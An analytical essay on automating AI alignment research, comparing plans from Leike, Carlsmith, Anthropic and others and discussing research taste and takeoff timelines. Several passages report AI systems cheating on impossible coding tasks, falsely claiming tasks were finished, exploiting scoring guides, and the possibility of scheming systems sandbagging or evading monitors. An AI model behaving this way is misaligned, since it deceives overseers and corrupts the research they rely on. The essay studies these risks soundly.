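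An assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and that each paper's result is four times as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, the chance of scheming would fall to about one in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about one in 11, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. Later research might expose the mistake, but perhaps only after the developer had released the system.

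This argument is about future systems, and evidence from current ones supports only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task 29% of the time. Those tests show that models will present bad work as good. But the testers caught these cases, so we can't use the results to estimate how many subtler errors get past reviewers.

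If Bowkis and colleagues are right, making the systems more capable would not solve the problem by itself. A top-level system trained on human approval might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be more convincing. Running many copies of a median-level system produces much more evidence, but someone has to work out how far all of it depends on the same assumptions.

### How similar AI-generated work is

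Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, measured how far copies of a model make the same choices. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of American stock-market data and six questions about how the market had changed. The agents could not see one another's work. All 150 fitted a steady trend over time. None calculated the change from one period to the next, although human teams often did in an earlier study with similar questions. Gao and Xiao also cite a separate experiment in which 158 runs of GPT-5.2 used a narrow range of methods.

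The agents still reached conflicting answers, because they measured different things. When asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by almost 5% a year. Some of these choices depended on the model. To measure how efficient the market was, all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 used one statistic, while 87% of the 100 running Sonnet 4.6 used another. A developer who ran only Opus would have seen every agent make the same choice and might have thought there was no other reasonable one.

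Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written criticism from AI reviewers did not bring their answers closer together, whereas feedback over several rounds had roughly halved the spread in the study of human teams. The agents did converge after reading the five papers that the AI reviewers had rated highest. For some measures the spread fell by 80% to 99%, and 62 of the 87 Sonnet agents that had used the statistic their model usually chose switched to the one in the top papers. Gao and Xiao describe this as imitation, but someone who read only the final reports could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

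The ideas models propose are also similar, though less so in newer models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models suggest hypotheses based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists who wrote those papers rated them. Models that answered immediately tended to suggest similar hypotheses, whichever company had made them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied ideas. The leading models of late 2026 all reason this way, so the ideas their copies propose may overlap less than older results suggest.

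However, every model was less likely than human scientists to suggest that an effect does not exist. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish such findings, so few appear in the models' training data. This could be a serious gap for alignment, because someone should test whether a safety method has no effect before a developer relies on it.

A developer could ask for such hypotheses directly, or give each copy a different method. Either would help with a gap that somebody has already noticed, but without the human teams for comparison, Gao and Xiao might not have realised that the agents were all ignoring a common method.

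### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because for much alignment research people don't have to recognise a good idea just by reading it. Scientists in physics and biology also argue over which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, but they have still made a great deal of clear progress because new data keep correcting their ideas. Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research should be at least as easy to check, because researchers can look inside an AI model and rerun an experiment at computer speed, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, for example, tests selected the best training methods without anyone having to judge the ideas.

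This makes the low agreement in TASTE less worrying. The proposals were all for empirical projects, and many of the disagreements were about how well a technique would work. If two projects are quick and need little computing power, a developer can run both and find out. If each takes four months and a large amount of computing power, the developer has to choose, and a wrong choice wastes that time and computing power.

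Carlsmith suggests using automated empirical research to improve how people judge conceptual research. One way is to test methods of judging it on questions whose answers are known. A developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the model to reach the same results. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether readers find more of them with an AI system's help. If a method works in many such trials, people have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

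People also judge work by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because of who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn to trust an AI system in a similar way, by studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones and by examining its inner workings. This is more difficult if the system is trying to mislead them.

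Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same experiments, but they doubt that the results would be enough. Success on tasks that people can grade is only indirect evidence about tasks that they can't. Many proposed methods of supervision divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but experts may still disagree about some of the parts. No existing method combines the parts well when their errors are related. Carlsmith also concedes that some judgements may remain too hard. For example, a large team with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however cleverly someone divided up the task.

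Another objection is that experiments depend on conceptual thinking. Suppose researchers build a tool to detect when a model is lying, but it actually detects hesitant wording. They could repeat their tests a hundred times and get the same misleading result, because every test has the same flaw. Carlsmith answers that once someone suggests the flaw, a new experiment can check for it. That is true, but someone has to suggest it first. If every copy of a median-level system overlooks the flaw, being able to run many experiments easily won't help.

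### Whether the judges must be as good as the researchers

If only top-level researchers can recognise top-level work, then a developer with median-level systems also needs top-level judges. But if checking research is much easier than producing it, median-level judges may be enough. There is some evidence that checking is easier. For example, a mathematician can follow a proof that they could never have found. In Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research, AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers, although the agents that wrote the papers could not fix them.

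It is harder to judge how promising an idea is. Bao and colleagues asked three AI models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales as the scientists, and the models' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. Using a judge that weak to pick the best of a thousand ideas is only about as good as using a perfect judge to pick the best of four or five.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. When a scientist had rated one idea above another, the model picked the same one between 62% and 69% of the time, depending on the field and on whether the question was about novelty, feasibility or truth. Reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed with one another 61% of the time, but that is a different task, so the model may not be better than a human reviewer. Still, the result shows that a developer can teach even a small model much of what ordinary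 scientists like.

A judge trained on ordinary scientists' preferences would be most useful if those scientists preferred the ideas most worth pursuing. The scientists in the study were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel, so the judge would probably favour familiar work. This might do little harm when choosing among routine experiments, but it would be a serious fault if Yudkowsky is right that most of the field can't recognise real progress, because the judge would learn to reject the ideas that matter.

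In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considers the worry that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI system that learns from their grades may just repeat their mistakes in convincing language. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how suddenly AI would become powerful, and many people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right.

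Clymer replies that the graders only have to recognise good reasoning, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes and admitting what is uncertain. They don't have to know the right answer. To stop the graders from rewarding agreement with their own views, developers could use questions on which the graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loans affect university enrolment, rather than questions about gun control. A system that learned good habits on these questions might then reach conclusions that its graders would never have reached. Developers could test this by training a system only on information up to 2020 and seeing whether it can discover what researchers found later.

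This plan depends on the system continuing to reason honestly when nobody can grade it, and Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the system is secretly pursuing another goal. Critics add that the worst AI-written work looks right, and that finding the mistake can take longer than doing the work from scratch. A grader who looks for signs of careful reasoning may reward a system that produces those signs without reasoning carefully.

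The difficulty of checking also depends on what the judge has to establish. If an AI system points out a flaw in a safety argument, a median-level researcher can often confirm that the flaw is real. If the system reports that it found no flaws, the researcher can confirm this only by searching for everything the system might have missed, which may take as much insight as writing the argument did. Median-level judges could therefore be able to reject many bad safety arguments but unable to confirm that an argument is sound.

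Nobody has tested directly whether the best alignment researchers judge research better than median ones. The ten people who scored the TASTE proposals had at most four years of experience, and Baig and colleagues did not compare them with leading researchers. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups to rank the same proposals, then carry out the ones each group liked and some that it rejected.

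## What each plan for handing over alignment research requires

There are four main plans for automating alignment research. Jan Leike and OpenAI proposed running a huge number of copies of a roughly human-level system. Carlsmith wants systems at least as good as the best human researchers. Other researchers want people to choose the research directions and AI systems to carry them out. Anthropic proposes starting with problems whose solutions a program can score, then using the results to help solve the rest.

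The plans are easier to compare in an imaginary laboratory with 20 leading researchers, who together work 800 hours a week, and 100,000 copies of an AI system as capable as the field's median alignment researcher. If each copy wrote one report a week and the leading researchers did nothing but read, they would have about 29 seconds for each report.

The laboratory also has 10,000 chips for experiments, separate from those that run the copies. A small experiment like those in Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures takes about half an hour on one chip, so each copy could run 34 of them a week. But if testing a new training method on a large model takes 1,000 chips for a week, the laboratory can run only ten such tests at a time. Large experiments will therefore have to wait for chips under every plan.

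### A human-level researcher in large numbers

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought it would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could look for the best of a hundred or a million ideas.

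OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme along these lines, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more and more capable systems. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

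In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike what "human-level" meant. Leike expected AI systems to take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace researchers one at a time, with people doing whatever was left. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, so that the same people could produce 100 or 1,000 times as much. He expected other developers to automate ordinary machine-learning tasks anyway, such as running experiments. His team's job was to automate the rest, including deciding which experiments to run.

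The imaginary laboratory shows why the last few tasks matter so much. If each copy works at a person's pace, the 20 researchers can keep up with 100,000 copies only if people do no more than 0.02% of the work. If people have to do 5% of it, the laboratory can produce at most 20 times what the researchers would produce alone, which is the output of 400 people, however many copies it runs. Writing code, running tests and reading transcripts would become much faster, but choosing projects and interpreting surprising results would have to wait until a researcher was free.

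Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Claude writes almost all of the team's research code, and that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time. That fraction will grow as everything else gets faster. If AI systems can't learn taste, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings, and having them rerun the most interesting experiments many times. This should work where a good result is easy to recognise. But he says his team made little progress in 2025 on training models to do hard tasks without clear right answers.

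Leike's current goal is a model "as good as us at alignment research" that people can trust more than themselves. "Us" means researchers at a leading AI developer, where the median researcher is probably well above the field's median. The imaginary laboratory's copies might therefore fall short of the model Leike wants, even though both are "human-level".

OpenAI's programme ended too early to test any of this. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the company disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. The team did publish experiments on having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but the shortage held back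 its more ambitious ideas. A team of 100,000 automated researchers might also be unable to get enough chips.

The most serious objection is that the copies would share errors of judgement that nobody could isolate and check. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. If a single model did most of the work, this correction would largely disappear. Routine tasks, such as choosing what to plot or which patterns to mention, also require judgement, so people can't keep the judgement for themselves and delegate the rest.

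Leike answers that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level system because alignment research is their own field. He also told Filan that researchers can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting a subtle flaw in a piece of work and measuring how often a person with an AI assistant finds it. They can then train a copy of the assistant to tell flawed work from sound work. If that copy detects many flaws that the assistant never mentions, the assistant is withholding information or not using its full ability. These tests could reveal a great deal about careless or dishonest assistants, but they can't reveal a kind of mistake that neither the people nor the model would come up with when planting flaws.

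### Systems at least as good as the best people

Carlsmith's plan requires AI systems at or above the level of top human experts, which could do whatever people could have done, but faster. He also argues that building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself meet the requirement. It could also be much easier, since people might be unable to align a superintelligence themselves but still able to build an excellent alignment researcher that can.

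Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the plan makes the most sense if the systems are at least somewhat better than the best people. If the systems only match the best people, the developer gains speed but not a more basic advantage.

This plan assumes the least about substitutability, since it doesn't depend on a thousand ordinary researchers being able to replace an exceptional one. But it does require the developer to recognise top-level work well enough to get it from a system capable of it. Carlsmith expects this to be the harder part. He thinks any AI system able to escape human control could probably do top-level alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors.

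So far, AI systems have matched the best people at proving given mathematical statements, but not at open-ended alignment research.

The imaginary laboratory's 100,000 copies don't meet Carlsmith's requirement, but they could help build a system that does. Carlsmith hopes that most of this work will be empirical, such as studying how models trained on easy problems behave on harder ones. Suppose the laboratory succeeds, and each copy of the new system costs ten times as much to run. It could then replace the 100,000 copies with 10,000 top-level ones, or 500 for each of the 20 leading researchers. The laboratory would no longer have to wait for those 20 people to choose research directions. Large experiments would still have to queue, but the laboratory would be better at choosing which ones to run.

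People could stay involved at that point. Carlsmith distinguishes reaching this level from handover, and suggests that people could review the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Until the laboratory had good reason to trust the new system, this review could still delay the use of the system's results.

A system this capable might be too dangerous to use before alignment is solved. Filan put a version of this objection to Leike, arguing that an excellent alignment researcher has to be creative, make plans and thoroughly understand how AI systems go wrong. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers already knew how to make it safe.

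Carlsmith replies that plenty of problems would remain, because superintelligence would bring many more. He also thinks the systems may have no hidden goals, because a research project can have a long-term aim without any single AI system having one. Each could work on a small, limited task. If the systems were scheming, developers could try to detect and prevent it, or use them only for research that people can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds the last option frightening. It would also help least with conceptual research, which people are worst at checking and where top-level ability may matter most. A scheming system might also do mediocre work on purpose, and its developers might not know that it could do better.

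One advantage of aiming lower is that developers can give up more ability for safety. Leike told Filan that the goal was to build a very useful automated researcher that people could trust, rather than the most capable one possible. Developers who gave up some of a chatbot's ability for safety might lose customers to rivals, but they don't face that risk with an automated researcher used inside a laboratory.

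### People choose the directions

If AI systems lack research taste, the best human researchers could supply it by deciding which questions to pursue. The AI systems would then need only median-level ability to carry out the work. This plan assumes that many copies of an AI system can replace skilled labour but not good judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect the early stages of automation to look like this, with people setting the targets and assembling the overall safety assessment. Later, AI systems would propose new lines of research, and people would act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

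The best evidence for the plan comes from Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026). They tested whether agents can create good benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that measure what AI models can do. An agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks that tested research skills. It then revised them after seeing how Muse Spark and a weaker model performed, for ten rounds in all. The tasks had to be hard but fair, so AI judges rejected any version with a serious fault, such as leaked answers or an impossible task.

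Without human direction, the agent produced an easy benchmark, on which Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100. When a person told the agent in one sentence to test whether models can tell if a paper's authors have really answered a reviewer's criticism, Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the resulting benchmark. Its score fell to 43.5 when a person instead wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. Li and colleagues also gave the agent detailed direction for a benchmark on whether models avoid research ideas that have already failed. Across these two benchmarks and three models, scores were 28 to 46.5 points lower with detailed direction than with none. One of the three models had played no part in the revisions, so the agent had not just found the weaknesses of the models it was testing against.

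People could also help after the work had begun. On a third benchmark, about faults in training code, the agent seemed to be stuck after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued the run both with and without three more instructions from a person. With the instructions, the agent got Muse Spark's score down to 64.2, compared with 88.1 without them. The instructions were to give the models a job lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade how the repaired code behaved.

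These effects are large but come from a handful of runs. Only one run had no human direction, and the agent also chose its own topic there. People supplied better sources along with the detailed instructions, so the sources may explain part of the improvement. The benefit was also smaller against a stronger model. On the benchmark about failed ideas, Opus 5 scored 84.4 with detailed direction and 90.7 with one sentence of direction. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

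The study also doesn't show that exceptional people have to provide the direction, because Li and colleagues did not compare better and worse human researchers. The three instructions that got the stalled run going again were sensible, and a median researcher could plausibly have thought of them. If so, the agent was below the median at this part of the work, and a median-level system would not have needed the help.

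Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. But in their experiment people had already chosen the tests and the agents only had to raise the scores, whereas the task in the Meta study was to decide what to test. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates these two kinds of work. He expects AI systems to take over designing and running experiments fairly soon, because AI developers need the same skills to make models more capable. He groups designing measures with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no clear way to tell whether it has made progress. If he is right, leading researchers are most useful for deciding what to measure and much less useful for suggesting how to improve a given score.

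The imaginary laboratory would run out of directions almost at once. If detailed instructions for a project take two working days to write, the 20 researchers can write 50 sets a week. If five copies spend two days on each project, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the laboratory could finish 70,000 projects a week, so the 50 sets would use less than 0.1% of the copies' time. The researchers could write 9,600 one-sentence directions a week at five minutes each, but directions that brief helped little in the Meta study. The copies could write the instructions themselves and leave the researchers to pick the best, but this plan would depend on how well people can judge a proposal in a few minutes.

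The obvious objection is that people would waste nearly all of the AI labour, while rivals who let AI systems choose their own directions would move faster. Leike replies that researchers will still get far more done than today if AI systems take over all the engineering. Fifty projects a week is a great deal for 20 people. That is enough if alignment needs a few good directions followed thoroughly, but not if it needs a wide search or if the people choose badly.

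### Starting with problems that a program can score

Anthropic's plan starts with work that benefits most from large numbers of ordinary attempts, so a median-level system, or perhaps a weaker one, may be good enough at first. Anthropic suggests that the main limit on alignment research could then become evaluating results rather than coming up with ideas.

The plan also needs a way to move from these problems to ones that no program can score. This is why Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first experiment. If agents find a much better way for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher, developers could use it to train the agents themselves on tasks that people judge poorly, such as planning a research project. People would be the weak teachers, and the agents would ideally develop better judgement than them.

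The first step has gone well. Agents have beaten modest human efforts on weak-to-strong supervision and on reducing common alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier account of the second experiment, also describes two runs on much larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each run, 12 agents worked for a week and reduced all ten failures together.

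Copies of one model can also be more inventive when they are required to be. Chen and colleagues ran extra agents that could try a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. On sycophancy, the novelty rating of the best method rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The AI judge's ratings may not match what experts would call new, but the result suggests that developers can make the copies think less alike.

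Nobody has yet shown that the second step works. The one weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on a production model brought no clear improvement, and using such a method to teach good research judgement would be much more ambitious.

This plan would keep the imaginary laboratory's copies busiest. Suppose each leading researcher takes a month to design a good set of tests for one problem. With 20 problems a month, 5,000 copies could work on each. At the pace of the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment, those copies could try about 150,000 methods in two days. Many would be near-repeats, and the highest scores would increasingly reflect luck. Finding methods would be fast, but designing tests and checking the winners would slow the work down. Chen and colleagues found that methods improved against a single benchmark did not carry over well, so researchers couldn't save much time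 by writing fewer tests for each problem.

Cheating would add to the queue. If each of the 100,000 copies submitted one method a day and cheated as often as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment, they would cheat about 2,400 times a day. Li and colleagues tested how well AI models can find cheating in the records of 169 research runs. The typical record contained 264 commands, one of which was part of a cheat. The best model, Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. An AI system had planted most of the cheats, so real ones may be easier or harder to find. If the laboratory's monitor missed a third of the 2,400 daily cases, about 800 would get through. People could examine the top few entries for each problem, which would stop many of the cheats that matter.

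A deeper objection is that alignment may have too few problems that can be scored both directly and safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer can test whether a model has become better at programming by giving it programs to write. But the most direct test of whether a powerful system is aligned is too dangerous to run, and a system could learn to do well on all the safer, less direct tests without becoming aligned. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to score.

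In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike replies that researchers have already made much of alignment measurable. For example, they can score how well a model behaves by having another AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving. For other problems, he suggests that researchers write a detailed scoring guide, let agents work to raise the score, and rewrite the guide whenever the agents find a way to exploit it. This can keep improving the guide as long as someone notices the exploits. As frmsaul points out, even if the plan only works for problems that a program can score, it would free people to work on the others.

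### How the plans compare and combine

| Plan | AI ability it requires | Can many copies replace better ones? | Who recognises good work? | What queues at the imaginary laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level systems in large numbers (Leike, OpenAI) | About that of researchers at a leading developer, on nearly every task | Yes, for most tasks | People with AI assistants | Any task left to people |
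| Top-level systems (Carlsmith) | At or above the best experts | They don't have to | People, using AI help and tests of the system's honesty | Building the system, then reviewing its work |
| People choose the directions | Median at carrying out research | Yes for labour, no for judgement | Leading researchers | Detailed instructions |
| Scorable problems first (Anthropic) | Median or lower to begin with, higher later | Yes, where a program can score attempts | A program, then AI systems trained to judge | Designing tests and checking winners |

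A laboratory could combine these plans. Its leading researchers could decide what to measure, and its median-level copies could search for methods that improve the scores. The laboratory could use those methods to train a better system and hand over research only when that system met Carlsmith's requirement. The median-level copies would then only have to help build a system that could replace the best researchers.

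This combination fails if the better system doesn't arrive before the laboratory has to stop relying on people. That might happen because the 20 researchers have fallen too far behind the work, or because a rival is about to release something dangerous. The laboratory would then have to hand over to median-level copies, which would have to choose their own research directions and judge their own results. The risk of this depends largely on how long AI systems take to improve from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

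## What the gap between median and best implies for timelines

If median-level systems are good enough, AI developers can automate most alignment research as soon as they have them. If the work needs top-level systems, developers must also wait for AI to improve from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's. That wait depends on how wide the gap is and how fast AI crosses it. Nobody has measured either for alignment research, but forecasters have estimated both for research that makes AI more capable.

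### From a gap in ability to a length of time

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far better than people at every mental task within about a year. To estimate how fast this could happen, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times if only skill at choosing experiments improved. This is weak evidence, because it comes from eight people's opinions about a hypothetical company. Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves guessed 4.

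They used the answer to estimate how much progress would speed up with a superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project's older definition describes it. They started with the company's existing staff and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the company | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
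| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| Nearly everyone is a copy, so there is less variety | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
| All four together | about 26 times |

Working 30 times as fast gives only a sevenfold gain because the researchers would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. The figure of 2.5 is the square root of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the square root because a real company already has some excellent people, so they assume it is halfway, in multiplicative terms, between a company with only median researchers and one with only the best.

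The penalty for lack of variety is admittedly a wild guess, but the middle of its range, about 0.5, cancels most of the gain from quality. With that penalty, a company that ran copies of its best researcher would progress only about 25% faster than one that ran copies of its whole staff. At the pessimistic end of the range, the first company would be slower.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not calculate the speedup from median-level systems, but we can estimate it from their figures. Dividing 26 by 6.25 gives about 4, so a developer with many fast median-level systems would make progress about four times as fast as people alone, if the copies lacked variety to the same degree. That would be very useful, though far less so than the 26-fold speedup from top-level systems.

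To turn the gap into time, they assume that each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the value of an AI system's work doubles r times. They suppose that the first system equal to the median researcher will take a total of about ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and guess that people working without AI would need another five years to build one equal to the best. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling in research. The value of the system's work would rise about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

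Other forecasters prefer lower values of r. Tom Davidson put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that it is near or below 1, because AI research depends so much on data and computing power for experiments. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions, people would need 10 × (5^(1/r) − 1) years to cross a fivefold gap, which is 12 years if r is 2, 28 years if it is 1.2 and 40 years if it is 1.

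AI systems would shorten the wait by doing much of the research themselves. Suppose they make research five times as fast when they match the median researcher and 25 times as fast when they match the best, with a steady percentage rise in between. Going from the median level to the best then takes about a tenth as long as it would take people alone, or six months if r is 4 and four years if r is 1.

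Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their high value on the grounds that Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older systems. They give more weight to abilities that older algorithms could never have reached with any amount of computing power. This disagreement resembles the one over whether enough median researchers can replace a great one, and neither has been settled.

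### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, in which research taste matters more. The model multiplies a company's research taste by how fast it can run experiments, so a company that doubles its taste learns twice as much from the same computing power.

In the model, taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The 99.9th percentile is slightly more than three standard deviations above the median, so a researcher k standard deviations above the median has roughly 3.7^(k/3) times the median taste. Compared with the median researcher, someone one standard deviation above gets about 1.5 times as much from each experiment, and someone two standard deviations above gets about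 2.4 times as much.

The figure of 3.7 is close to 4.1, the gap between the best physicist in a thousand and the median one in Sinatra and colleagues' citation data. This is mildly reassuring, since the forecasters relied on people's opinions of their colleagues. But it could be a coincidence, because citations per paper and value per experiment are different things.

The formula becomes more speculative beyond the human range. It implies that an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as well, and one critic said there was no way to know whether that is true. The forecasters replied that the full model includes an upper limit on taste. They also used a survey of 12 people to check the formula within the human range. If the formula is right, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor near the top of that range as lower down.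 The answers implied a ratio between the two factors of 1.01 for a group of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a group of 100, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Twelve people's guesses can't show much, but they give no sign that the formula fails within the human range.

A more serious criticism is that the model averages the taste of everyone at the company, so in a company of 1,000 the best three contribute only about 1% of the total. The same critic pointed out that they surely contribute more, because they set research directions for the others. Average taste in such a company is about 1.1 times the median, but if everyone followed the best three, the company's taste might be close to 3.7 times the median. The forecasters had meant to replace the average with something better, but ran out of time.

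This choice affects how valuable median-level systems seem. In the model, AI systems replace the judgement of any researcher whose taste is worse than theirs. Systems with median taste would replace the judgement of the lower half of the company, raising the company's average taste by about 12%. Systems as good as the best researcher in a thousand would multiply that average by 3.4.

If a few leaders already choose every direction, median-level systems add nothing to the company's taste before handover. At handover, the company's taste would fall from about 3.7 to 1, and it would learn about a quarter as much from each experiment. A developer planning to hand alignment research to median-level systems should worry most about this loss, but a forecast based on average taste leaves it out.

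### How fast AI systems are improving

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2031. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for the automation of coding more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI systems were completing longer tasks sooner than expected. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

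The main reason for the last change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

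When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In the median case, AI systems had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which suggests that the step from there to a superhuman AI researcher takes about five months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's estimate by November, so the model did not capture something important about AI research.

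METR also measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that rate continued, time horizons would reach a month of skilled work (about 170 hours) in autumn 2027 and a year of it in autumn 2028.

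METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the dates above by only about four months. METR may also have recruited more able people for the harder tasks, a bias that the re-analysis could not test and that could change the doubling time too.

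A time horizon can't show when AI systems will match the best researchers, since a median researcher can also spend a year on a project. The tasks used to measure time horizons also have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's results on tasks without such answers. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill much closer to what conceptual alignment research needs than coding is.

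Hall and Myers (2026) found the same split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This allows 18 months to get from intern to researcher, but "researcher" could mean a median one or one of the best. Company leaders' forecasts deserve some weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had underestimated progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

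Other informed people still disagree by a decade or more. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel expected it by 2030 and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

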